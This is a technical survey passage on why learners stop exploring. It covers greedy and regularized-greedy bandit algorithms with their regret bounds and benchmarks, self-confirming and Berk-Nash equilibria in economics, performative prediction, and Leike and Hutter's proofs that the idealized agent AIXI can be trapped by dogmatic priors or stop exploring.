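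Exploration also loses more reward when there are many arms. Suppose a run lasts 10,000 rounds and there is a very large supply of arms whose average rewards range evenly from 0 to 1. The best of 10 random arms falls short of 1 by about 0.09 on average, which adds up to about 900 in lost reward over the run. With 100 arms, that loss drops to about 100, and trying each arm once loses about 50. With 1,000 arms, the loss from the shortfall is only 10, but trying each arm once loses 500. Bayati and colleagues prove that, under such a prior, no algorithm can achieve expected regret below the order of √T or k, whichever is smaller, where T is the number of rounds and k the number of arms. When k is larger than √T, a standard optimistic algorithm wastes too many rounds trying all the arms. It comes close to the best possible rate if it first picks √T arms at random and ignores the rest.

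How well the greedy rule does depends on the noise. The proof relies on the probability that a good arm's running average stays above a threshold forever. If rewards are 0 or 1, an arm with a mean close to 1 rarely gives a 0, and this probability has a fixed positive minimum. Greedy regret is then at most on the order of the larger of k and T/k, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best possible rate at k = √T. For more general noise, Bayati and colleagues prove only a bound on the order of the larger of k and T/√k. This bound is smallest with T^(2/3) arms. For 10,000 rounds, that is 464 arms and a bound of order 464, compared with 100 for 0-or-1 rewards.

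The greedy rule did better in simulations than these bounds suggest. Bayati and colleagues ran 400 simulations with normal noise for each of two combinations of k and T. The greedy rule restricted to a random subset of arms had lower regret than every other algorithm they tested. The others included optimistic algorithms and Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each arm from its current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. These two kinds of algorithm kept returning to mediocre arms that the greedy rule had quickly dropped.

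*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* removes the assumption that the arms' averages come from a known kind of distribution. For any ε > 0, its bound on the regret with K arms is

T × e^(−Nε²/2) + 3εT + 6K/ε + (the cost of pulling each arm once)

where N is the number of arms within ε of the best. The first term covers runs in which every one of these arms starts badly, the second covers settling on an arm that is only nearly the best, and the third covers pulls of worse arms. For ε = 0.1, the exponential factor is 0.007 with 1,000 near-best arms, 0.61 with 100, and 0.995 with one. The bound is therefore useless if only one action is acceptable. Even with many good arms, it guarantees sublinear regret only if their number grows with the horizon, since ε must shrink to keep the second term small.

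The same paper applies the greedy rule to arms on a continuous scale by limiting the choice to evenly spaced points. It compares the rule's regret guarantee with that of MOSS, an optimistic algorithm whose regret grows at the best possible rate. In one example, the greedy rule has the better guarantee up to about 12,000 rounds. If the learner doesn't know how smoothly rewards change along the scale, the greedy rule has a better guarantee than another rate-optimal algorithm up to about 10⁴⁶ rounds. Both comparisons are between upper bounds, so the order may differ for actual regret.

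### Short horizons

Linear regret can be small over a short run. In another example from that paper, two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. There is a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 probability that the first pulls favour the worse arm and lock the greedy learner into it. Over 100 rounds, this possibility adds 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8 to expected regret, the same as one extra pull of the worse arm. Over 10,000 rounds, it adds as much as 100 extra pulls, and a modest amount of exploration would have added less.

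Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, turn this comparison into a rule. Their learner pulls each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest score

(S + α) / (N + β)

where S is the number of times the arm has paid 1 and N the number of times the learner has pulled it. With α = β = 0, this is the plain greedy rule. Otherwise, the learner acts as if each arm had already had β pulls with α successes. The score is then a weighted average of the arm's record and the starting value α/β, and the starting value counts for less with every pull. The theory requires α/β to be at least as high as the best arm's true average, so every arm starts with an optimistic score.

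In an example with α = β = 4, two arms pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average. If the better arm first returns 0 and the worse arm returns 1, their scores are 4/5 = 0.8 and 5/5 = 1, so the learner pulls the worse arm again. If the next two pulls return 0, that arm's score falls to 5/7, or about 0.71, and the learner goes back to the better arm, whereas a plain greedy learner would never go back.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind always settles on a single arm eventually. They split its regret into the cost of settling on a worse arm and the cost of the delay before it gives up on other arms. Both depend on the margin D = α − p₁β, where p₁ is the best arm's average. With two arms whose averages differ by δ, their approximation for the probability of settling on the worse arm becomes

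½ × e^(−2Dδ / (p₁(1 − p₁)))

The resulting loss is this probability times δT. The delay costs about D, because the worse arm's score takes roughly D/δ pulls to fall below the better arm's average, and each pull costs δ. A larger margin makes the first cost exponentially smaller and raises the second in proportion. For averages of 0.6 and 0.5, the formulas give these estimates:

| Margin D | Probability of settling on the worse arm | Total regret, 1,000 rounds | Total regret, 100,000 rounds |
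|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.4% | 11.4 | 946 |
| 4.5 | 1.2% | 5.7 | 122 |
| 10 | 0.012% | 10.0 | 11.2 |

The best margin is about 4.5 for the shorter run and 10 for the longer one. With any fixed margin, regret eventually grows linearly, but the slope can be too small to matter much within the horizon. The approximation is exact only in the limit of strong regularization, but it also closely matched simulated regret at moderate strengths.

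In practice the learner doesn't know the true averages. One version of the rule estimates them from the data and recalculates α and β whenever the most-pulled arm has doubled its number of pulls. Another version also doesn't need to know the horizon. Zhou and colleagues compared both with thirteen existing algorithms in 24 settings, each with 100 random problems and 5,000 runs per problem. The table gives average regret for runs of 600 rounds per arm. Information-directed sampling, one of the strongest competitors, balances the expected loss from a pull against how much the pull would reveal about which arm is best.

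| Setting | Regularized greedy, horizon known | Regularized greedy, horizon unknown | Information-directed sampling | Thompson sampling | Plain greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, uniform averages | 4.11 | 4.16 | 4.75 | 6.04 | 42.5 |
| 5 arms, uniform averages | 17.2 | 18.0 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 132 |
| 2 arms, Poisson-based averages | 7.21 | 7.28 | 7.93 | 9.62 | 43.1 |
| 5 arms, Poisson-based averages | 32.3 | 33.6 | 34.8 | 46.7 | 197 |

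The version of regularized greedy that knows the horizon had the lowest regret of all usable algorithms in all 24 settings, on average 13.5% below the strongest competitor that finished. This average is inflated because information-directed sampling ran out of time in five settings. With five arms and Poisson-based averages, the measured advantage jumps from 8.4% to 20.5% when information-directed sampling drops out. Regularized greedy also needs much less computation. In the first setting of the table, it took 2.81 seconds per problem, while information-directed sampling took 6,211.

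Plain greedy choice did far worse than Thompson sampling in every setting, so the experiments support a greedy rule with a carefully chosen amount of optimism. This optimism replaces much of the exploration used in other algorithms.

### A comparison on more than 500 datasets

In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2021) tested the plain greedy rule on a much wider range of problems. They turned 524 supervised learning datasets, including medical, gene expression and text data, into contextual bandit problems. In 516 of these datasets, each example has one correct label. The learner sees an example, picks a label, and observes only the loss for that label.

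The next table compares greedy choice with four other methods. Each entry is the number of datasets on which greedy choice was significantly better minus the number on which it was significantly worse. RegCB is an optimistic method. Cover-NU trains several decision rules to differ from one another and chooses among their recommendations. Bag approximates Thompson sampling. The researchers coded the loss either as −1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, or as 0 and 1.

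| Greedy compared with | 322 datasets, common settings, −1/0 | 322 datasets, common settings, 0/1 | 521 datasets, settings tuned to each, −1/0 | 521 datasets, settings tuned to each, 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | −9 | −62 | −32 | −121 |
| Cover-NU | +11 | −17 | −88 | −145 |
| Bag | +48 | +38 | −21 | −69 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +53 | +51 | +59 | +6 |

With common settings and the −1/0 coding, which generally worked better on these datasets, greedy choice came a close second to RegCB. It fell to third with the 0/1 coding, and to fourth when the researchers tuned every method to each dataset. Bietti and colleagues suggest that greedy choice may have gained less from tuning because it has fewer settings to adjust. Greedy choice still beat epsilon-greedy, which explores by picking actions at random, in all four comparisons.

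Bietti and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to the diversity of contexts, and possibly also to random tie-breaking and noise in the learning process. On some datasets, though, greedy choice did much worse than Cover-NU. A learner that never randomizes also collects no data on what other actions would have earned in the same situations, so engineers cannot reliably use its logs to evaluate a different decision rule.

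### Rare, costly and irreversible errors

These results concern typical performance, which a rare error may barely affect. A mistake with a regret of 0.5 in a situation that arises once in 10,000 rounds adds only 0.5 to expected regret over 10,000 rounds, less than the gap of 1.29 between information-directed sampling and Thompson sampling in the first row of Zhou and colleagues' results. Rare situations also provide little data for correcting the mistake. In Slivkins and colleagues' main theorem for contextual bandits, the upper bound on greedy regret is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest context. If that context appears once in 10,000 rounds, this factor alone multiplies the bound by 10,000.

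The proofs also assume that one disastrous round cannot outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues assume rewards of 0 or 1, and the other models keep average rewards within fixed limits and make extreme noise very unlikely. Expected regret also makes a small chance of a large loss equivalent to a certain small loss. With a margin of 4.5 and 1,000 rounds, the learner has a 1.2% chance of settling on the worse arm and losing about 100, which is an expected loss of 1.2. A company testing web pages may accept that risk, but a hospital might prefer the larger margin, which has a higher average loss but a much smaller chance of a permanent mistake.

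Finally, the guarantees do not protect against actions with irreversible effects. In the standard bandit model, the same arms remain available whatever the learner has done. Kannan and colleagues do allow later contexts to depend on earlier actions, but they measure regret against the best arm in the contexts that actually occur. So if an action makes every later option worse, the learner can still have low regret from then on by choosing the best of those worse options. Adding exploration would not solve this, because trying an action to learn about it can itself put the learner in a situation it cannot leave.

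## Self-confirming beliefs in game theory and economics

The result of an untried move in a game depends on how other players would respond to it, whereas the average reward of an untried arm in a bandit problem is a fixed number. A player with a wrong belief about the others' response may avoid a profitable move, and then never sees how they would have responded.

Economists usually analyse games through Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, so it includes responses to moves that nobody makes. Fudenberg and Levine (1993) defined a weaker condition in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player responds optimally to beliefs about the others, and these beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the players follow their strategies. Beliefs about what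 would happen after other moves can be wrong, and the players never see anything that contradicts them, however often they repeat the game.

A learner locked into an inferior arm also fits this definition, with chance as the only other player, because its value estimate is correct for the arm it pulls but wrong for the better arm.

### A central bank that never tries low inflation

Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, give an example based on a model by Sargent, Williams and Zha. The US central bank (the Fed) chooses high or low inflation. A consumer who represents the public sees this choice and then chooses high or low unemployment. The Fed gets 2 points for low unemployment and 1 for low inflation, while the consumer gets 1 for low unemployment.

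| | Consumer chooses low unemployment | Consumer chooses high unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fed chooses low inflation | Fed 3, consumer 1 | Fed 1, consumer 0 |
| Fed chooses high inflation | Fed 2, consumer 1 | Fed 0, consumer 0 |

Suppose the consumer would choose low unemployment whatever the Fed does, but the Fed believes that low inflation would lead to high unemployment. It expects 1 point from low inflation and 2 from high inflation, so it chooses high inflation and gets the 2 points it expected. Low inflation would have earned it 3. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the Fed's choice is not a best response to what the consumer would actually do. The Fed doesn't have to be certain for this to happen. If it thinks that low inflation would bring low unemployment with probability q, it expects 1 + 2q points from low inflation, which is less than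 2 for any q below one half.

A Nash equilibrium can produce the same outcome. If the consumer really plans to respond to low inflation with high unemployment, the Fed is right to avoid low inflation. The plan doesn't hurt the consumer, who never has to carry it out because the Fed never chooses low inflation. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) reports that in two-player games, every outcome of a self-confirming equilibrium is also the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, if everyone in the same role holds the same beliefs. Someone who sees only high inflation and low unemployment therefore can't tell whether the Fed is mistaken.

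Three-player games can have self-confirming outcomes that cannot occur in any Nash equilibrium. In one example from the same review, players 1 and 2 earn 1 each if both stay in an arrangement. If either leaves, player 3 chooses left or right without knowing which of them did. Left gives 3 to player 1 and nothing to player 2, and right does the reverse. Player 1 stays because he expects player 3 to choose right, and player 2 stays because she expects left. They cannot both be correct. Whatever player 3 would do, even if player 3 chose at random, at least one of them would earn 1.5 or more on average by leaving. But as long as both stay, player 3 never has to choose, so neither learns what player 3 would do.

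Players can sometimes correct such errors without trying the move. If the Fed knew that the consumer always prefers low unemployment, it could deduce how the consumer would respond to low inflation. Some errors also show up in ordinary play. Fudenberg and Levine note that a purely speculative trade cannot last in a self-confirming equilibrium, because some traders must lose and will notice. But bidders in a sealed-bid auction who learn only the winning bid can stay wrong about how their rivals bid.

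Fudenberg and Levine also use the Fed example to explain why the Fed in the 1960s believed that slightly higher inflation could permanently reduce unemployment, a view that economists now widely reject. But Sargent, Williams and Zha argue that a self-confirming equilibrium explains neither the accelerating inflation of the 1970s nor its fall in the 1980s. In their more detailed model, some relevant data arrive even while inflation is high, so the policymaker gradually learns. Fudenberg and Levine accept that self-confirming equilibrium may describe the short run better than the long run.

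In macroeconomics, false beliefs about untried policies also underlie the Lucas critique. It warns that people may change their behaviour when policy changes, so past data can mislead a government about a new policy. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, compare this problem with self-confirming beliefs. A government that overrates a new policy may adopt it and see it fail, whereas a government that underrates the policy may never try it. Underestimates also last longer than overestimates in bandit problems.

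### Why patient players experiment, and why they stop

Whether a rational player explores depends on patience, which economists measure with a discount factor. With a factor of 0.95, a reward next year counts 95% as much as the same reward this year.

Suppose the Fed considers two theories. Under the pessimistic theory, low inflation always brings high unemployment. Under the optimistic theory, low inflation brings low unemployment in 80% of years, so its average payoff is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 a year, compared with 2 for high inflation. The optimistic theory is true, but the Fed gives it a probability of only 10%.

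A year of low inflation then yields 0.1 × 2.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.16 in expectation, which is 0.84 less than high inflation. There is an 8% chance of low unemployment, which would prove the optimistic theory and bring an extra 0.6 in every later year. At a discount factor of 0.95, those extra payoffs have a present value of 0.6 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 11.4, so the expected gain is 8% of that, or 0.91. This slightly exceeds the loss of 0.84, so the trial is just worthwhile. If it fails, the probability of the optimistic theory drops to 2.2%. A second trial would lose 0.97 for an expected gain of 0.20, so the Fed returns to high inflation for good. Since the optimistic theory is true, the probability of this outcome is 20%.

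| Discount factor | Failed trials before the Fed gives up | Probability that it gives up on the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 4% |
| 0.999 | 3 | 0.8% |

A very impatient Fed behaves like a greedy learner and never tries low inflation. More patience makes a permanent mistake less likely, but at any discount factor below 1 the Fed eventually, and rationally, stops testing.

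In *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) model players from large populations who meet at random and play the same game many times during a finite life. Players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and newcomers replace those who leave, so some players are always still learning. Fudenberg and Levine prove that if lives are long and players are very patient, behaviour in the steady state approximates a Nash equilibrium. Nobody then keeps avoiding a profitable move because of an untested belief about what it would bring. The proof assumes that players' initial beliefs do not rule out any way the others might play.

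Even very patient players can keep other false beliefs. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), also by Fudenberg and Levine, illustrates this with a law from the Code of Hammurabi. An accused person had to leap into the river. If he drowned, the accuser received his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. The law relies on the belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why the lawmakers did not use a simpler superstition, such as the belief that lightning strikes criminals.

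They answer that patient young people would test the lightning belief by committing a few crimes and would find that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else. The belief would then stop deterring crime. Under the river law, young people who commit crimes face accusations and risk drowning, so they learn that crime leaves them worse off. To discover that the innocent drown as often as the guilty, an accuser would have to make false accusations. But accusers can act only after a crime, and crimes are rare because the law deters them. An accuser would seldom be able to use the knowledge, so even a patient one has little reason to risk finding out.

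*Learning and Equilibrium* calculates how quickly experiments become scarce when every player experiments with probability 1/t in round t. A player who moves in every round makes about 7.5 experiments on average in the first 1,000 rounds, and the expected number keeps growing without limit. A player who gets to move only when somebody else experiments will experiment in round t with probability 1/t², so the expected number of experiments never exceeds 1.65. If players instead experiment with a fixed probability, they eventually learn the consequences of every move, at least in games where they see all earlier moves and no two outcomes are equally good for a player. The drawback is that they never stop experimenting. Fudenberg and Levine also point out that players experiment less when the possible losses are large.

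### Learning with a wrong model

The seller with the wrong demand curve could have found the error by charging another price, because the true curve was among those the seller considered. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study learners who do not consider the true model. Such learners can stay wrong even if they keep trying every action.

In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given the player's belief, and that belief gives positive probability only to the models that fit best among those the player considers. Esponda and Pouzo measure fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which a model's log-probabilities for the observed results fall short of those of the true distribution. If the noise is normal with a fixed variance, the best-fitting model is the one that least squares would find. Actions the player takes more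 often count for more in this average, so a change in behaviour can change which model fits best.

One of their examples comes from a story by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, gives praise or criticism, and then watches the student perform again. In truth, the two performances are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the feedback has no effect. The instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the feedback plus noise. Misleading feedback, such as criticism of an above-average performance, carries a penalty that grows with the performance's distance from the average.

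Suppose the instructor starts honestly, criticizing performances below 0 and praising those above. The criticized students average −0.8 and the praised students +0.8, but both groups average 0 next time. The instructor concludes that criticism raises performance by 0.8 and praise lowers it by 0.8. Criticizing somewhat above-average performances now seems worthwhile, and doing so changes the data and therefore the estimates.

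If the cost is 1.8 times the distance from the average, this process has an equilibrium in which the instructor criticizes every performance less than about one standard deviation above the average. Criticized students start at −0.3 on average and praised ones at 1.5, so criticism seems to beat praise by 1.8, which equals the cost of criticizing at a distance of 1. The instructor criticizes 84% of performances instead of half, and the unnecessary criticism adds a cost of almost 0.3 per student.

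The instructor praises and criticizes many students forever, so no data are missing. A little random experimentation would not help much. If a coin toss decided the feedback for one student in ten, and the instructor still pooled all the data, the limit for criticism would fall only from about 1 to 0.79. If the coin decided every time, both groups would start from the same average and the supposed effect of feedback would disappear. The instructor could also find the mistake in the existing records. Under the instructor's model, a criticized student who first scored 0.5 should next do 2.5 points better than one who scored −2, but the records show no difference. An instructor who considers only models of this form will not use that evidence.

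Esponda and Pouzo show that when the learner's models include the truth, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if the data single out one prediction for every action, and a self-confirming equilibrium if the data leave some predictions open. Their main theorem is that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that behaviour will settle down or that learners can reach every such equilibrium. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) applies Berk-Nash equilibrium to Markov decision problems, where an action also affects the situation the learner faces next.

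### Predictions that change what they predict

In the instructor's case, feedback had no effect on the students. Economists have long worried about the opposite case, in which a forecast changes the outcome. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to 1928 work on economic forecasting. Perdomo and colleagues gave it a general form for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

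Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use the model with those settings. The loss ℓ(θ; z) measures the model's error on a case z. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of solution:

- A stable point θ_S has the lowest average loss of all θ on data from D(θ_S). Its own data give no reason to change it.
- An optimal point θ_O has the lowest average loss when the developer tests each θ on the data D(θ) that it would itself produce.

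A developer can search for a stable point by repeated retraining. The developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits the next model to that data, and repeats. Each step is greedy in that the developer picks the best model for the current data and ignores how the new model will change the data.

For example, suppose a bank charges more interest when it predicts a higher default rate, and the extra interest causes some borrowers to default. If the predicted default rate is θ, the actual rate is 0.1 + 0.6θ. If the bank first predicts that no one will default, 10% of borrowers do. If it then always predicts the last rate it observed, the default rate rises to 16%, then 19.6%, and approaches 25%. A prediction of 25% is exactly right, because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25.

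This stable point is a poor one by the bank's own measure. With a prediction of 0.25, the average squared error per borrower is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the bank had kept its prediction at 0, only 10% of borrowers would have defaulted and the error would have been 0.10, the lowest for any prediction from 0 to 1. Retraining moves the bank away from this optimum because a prediction of 0 is below the 10% default rate it produces, so a prediction of 0.1 fits the resulting data better.

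*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out three conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable point. The loss must curve upwards everywhere with a strength of at least γ. Its slope with respect to θ must change by at most β for each unit of change in θ or in the data. Finally, a change of one unit in θ may shift the distribution of the data by at most ε, where

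ε < γ / β.

For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. In the bank's case, ε is 0.6. If any of the three conditions fails, the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

Suppose drivers avoid a road when its congestion forecast, θ, is high, and actual congestion is 10 − 1.2θ, so that ε = 1.2. If each day's forecast equals the previous day's congestion, a forecast of 5 is followed by forecasts of 4, 5.2, 3.76 and 5.49, and the swings keep growing. Economists know of similar cycles in markets where producers expect yesterday's price to continue. In a laboratory market that Fudenberg and Levine describe in *Whither Game Theory?*, this rule would have made the price swing between extremes, but the participants' prices settled fairly quickly near the equilibrium value of 65. Fudenberg and Levine calculated that if participants instead expected the average of the last two prices,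 prices would converge at about the observed speed. Forecasting the average of the last two days' congestion would also make the traffic forecasts converge.

*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to several predictors at once. At equilibrium, each model is optimal for the data that all the deployed models jointly produce, and retraining converges to a unique equilibrium under a similar condition. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* connects stability with the retraining of language models, where repeated training on generated text can make rare kinds of text disappear. Convergence to a stable point doesn't show that the point is a good one. To find an optimal point, the developer has to learn how the data respond to different models. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, researchers have used bandit methods, among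 other methods, to do this.

### Three causes of a confirmed error

The Fed, the instructor and the bank all see data that seem to support what they are doing, but for different reasons.

| Cause | Example | Evidence of the error in existing data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An untested action | The Fed avoids low inflation | None | Try the action often enough |
| A wrong model class | The instructor overlooks regression to the mean | Present, but no model under consideration can fit it | Consider other models |
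| A prediction that alters its target | The bank's forecast causes defaults | None at a stable point, where the forecast is accurate | Deploy different forecasts and compare the results |

These causes can occur together. The bank has never kept its forecast at 0 for long, so it also has an untested action. Exploration alone may not help. Suppose the bank returns to a forecast of 0 for one month in ten, but fits its next forecast to the pooled defaults of all months. It then has the data to see that the low forecast is better, but the pooled default rate still leads it to forecast about 22%. To benefit from the experiment, it has to record which forecast it used each month and compare the forecasts' average losses.

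## Proofs about general-purpose Bayesian agents

A greedy learner may get stuck because it ignores what a trial could teach it. A more capable agent would plan ahead, value information, and allow for every way the world might work. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) introduced AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of such an agent. Later proofs show that AIXI can get stuck too.

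### How AIXI works

AIXI interacts with an unknown environment step by step. In each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, based on the latest action and everything that happened before. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, and gives each environment ν a prior weight, such as

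w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment with a 10-bit program starts with a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and one with a 20-bit program with about 1 in a million. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every step. The weighted average of all the environments is called the mixture, ξ.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. Its value is the expected discounted average of future rewards, so a policy that earns 0.2 at every step has a value of 0.2. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under the mixture. It therefore tries an unfamiliar action whenever, under the mixture, the expected later gains exceed the expected loss from trying it. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so it serves as an idealization.

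The length of a program depends on the programming language. Theorists represent the language as a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. AIXI's prior depends on which machine is used.

### Learning only about its own behaviour

AIXI's forecast of its own future reward converges to the true value. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, calls this "on-policy value convergence". In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI generally does not learn the value of actions it does not take.

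This happens because Bayes' rule shifts weight between two environments only when their predictions differ about something the agent observes. Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button. Environments A and B make identical predictions for the left button but different ones for the right, and A starts with twice the weight of B. If the agent presses only the left button, A will still have twice the weight of B after a million presses, even if B is the true environment. The agent can predict everything it sees and still be mistaken about what the right button does, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

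### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter use this fact to build a prior that ties AIXI to almost any behaviour. They start with an arbitrary computable policy π, an ordinary mixture ξ and a small positive number ε. They then define a punishing environment ν, which behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, it pays 0 forever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

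This mixture still gives every computable environment some weight. Its two coefficients add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes. No observation can count against ν, so its share of the total weight stays at

½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε).

For ε = 0.1, the punishing environment keeps 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the weight, and the ordinary mixture ξ keeps the other 9%. Deviating from π earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 under ξ, so the agent expects at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, from deviating. Following π has the same expected value as it does under ξ, because both parts of the new mixture make the same predictions while the agent follows π. An agent that expects more than 0.1 from π will therefore never deviate.

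Suppose π is "always press the left button", which gives a reward of 0.2 per step, while the right button would actually give 1. The agent expects 0.2 from pressing left and at most 0.091 from pressing right, so it presses left. It loses 0.8 at every step, and further left presses do not change the comparison. If its expected reward from π fell far enough, it might try the right button, since it would give up little reward by doing so.

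Patience does not help the dogmatic agent, which believes that a failed trial would lose it all future reward. The proof holds for any degree of patience. Patience did reduce the risk of a permanent mistake for the central bank that never tried low inflation, because a failed trial there meant only one bad year.

The same construction makes AIXI fail at simple tasks. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit in a sequence of zeros and ones. If π predicts only every third bit correctly, it earns 1/3 on average, so a suitable dogmatic prior keeps the agent following π, even though random guessing would get half the bits right. In a bandit problem, the prior can make AIXI keep choosing any arm with a positive expected reward.

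Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version that does not need the mixture to be one of the environments. It pairs each environment with a twin that punishes deviation and moves a share 1 − ε of the environment's weight to that twin. With ε = 0.1, the agent then estimates the value of deviating to be at most 0.1.

### The indifference prior

Another of Leike and Hutter's priors makes AIXI indifferent between all actions if the agent cares only about its first m steps. With two possible actions, 0 and 1, the machine that defines this prior reads m extra bits at the start of each program, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment; otherwise it passes the action on unchanged.

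Under the prior, the extra bits act like coin tosses, so the environment receives 0 or 1 with equal probability whichever action the agent picks. Discovering an earlier swap does not help, because each step has its own bit. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The construction works only for the chosen m, so the theorem no longer applies if the agent's lifetime becomes longer while the machine stays the same.

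### Claims that AIXI is optimal

These results undermine several earlier claims about AIXI. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. For any two policies that behave differently, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's choice and 0 forever after the second's. Neither policy therefore does at least as well as the other in every environment, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts foolishly.

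AIXI also has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter. The score is a policy's average value over all environments, weighted by the prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the value of π in environment ν. AIXI maximizes this sum by definition if the measure and the agent use the same prior. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another prior. Conversely, for any computable policy there is a prior under which it scores almost as high as possible. That includes the policy of doing nothing.

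Pure prediction does not have this problem. When a Bayesian predictor forecasts a computable sequence, changing the universal Turing machine changes the bound on its total number of errors only by a constant. The predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so its data can correct a bad prior. AIXI's actions determine which data it receives, and Leike and Hutter conclude that no similar theorem can hold for it.

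### Whether the priors are too contrived to matter

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their two priors "should be considered unnatural", but they know of no accepted definition of a natural machine that would exclude them. This weakens one defence of AIXI, that nobody would choose a prior with such a threat built into it. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a definition by looking for a stable probability distribution over universal machines, based on how easily they can simulate each other, but he found that no such distribution exists.

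Another proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, with few extra bits. This doesn't settle which machine should be the standard, and it may not exclude dogmatic priors. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the dogmatic machine for ε = 0.1 needs at most four extra bits to imitate the standard machine. The number of extra bits the standard machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one depends largely on the length of the descriptions of the standard machine and π, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description. The indifference prior does worse on this test because its bound for imitating the standard machine is m bits, which is large for an agent with a long lifetime.

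### A failure that occurs with every prior

An earlier result by Laurent Orseau does not need a specially designed prior. It concerns asymptotic optimality, the requirement that an agent eventually does as well as an agent that knows the true environment μ. At each step, the remaining gap is

V\*(h) − V(h)

where h is the history so far, V\*(h) is the highest value any policy could achieve in μ from that point on, and V(h) is the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment under consideration. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, report that Hutter had conjectured a weak form of this property for AIXI, and that Orseau disproved it in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

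Leike's version of the proof starts with an environment where one action, "stay", always gives a reward of 0.5. The other action, "explore", leads down a corridor with no reward before the agent can return. The corridor gets longer over time, so that exploring at step t has a true value of at most 1/t.

Suppose this environment is the true one and has a prior weight of 0.01. It is deterministic and always predicts correctly, so its weight never drops below 0.01, and the agent can always expect at least 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 from staying. If the agent kept exploring forever, its forecasts when it explores would have to approach the true value, which is below 0.005 after step 200. It would then eventually explore while rating exploration below staying, which is impossible because AIXI always picks the action it rates highest. So at some point the agent stops exploring for good.

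Another environment is identical up to that point, but exploring afterwards gives access to a reward of 1 in every step. The agent has had the same experiences, so it stays and forever gets 0.5 less per step than it could. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". A different prior changes when the agent stops exploring, but for every prior there is an environment in which the agent loses reward because it stopped.

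This counterexample is also contrived, since the better reward appears only after the agent has stopped exploring. Hutter proved that Bayesian agents become optimal in a more forgiving class of environments, finite Markov decision processes where the agent can always return to every state, provided that the agent plans further and further ahead as time passes. Fully exploring the environment then takes up a shrinking share of the agent's planning horizon. If the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent in these environments.

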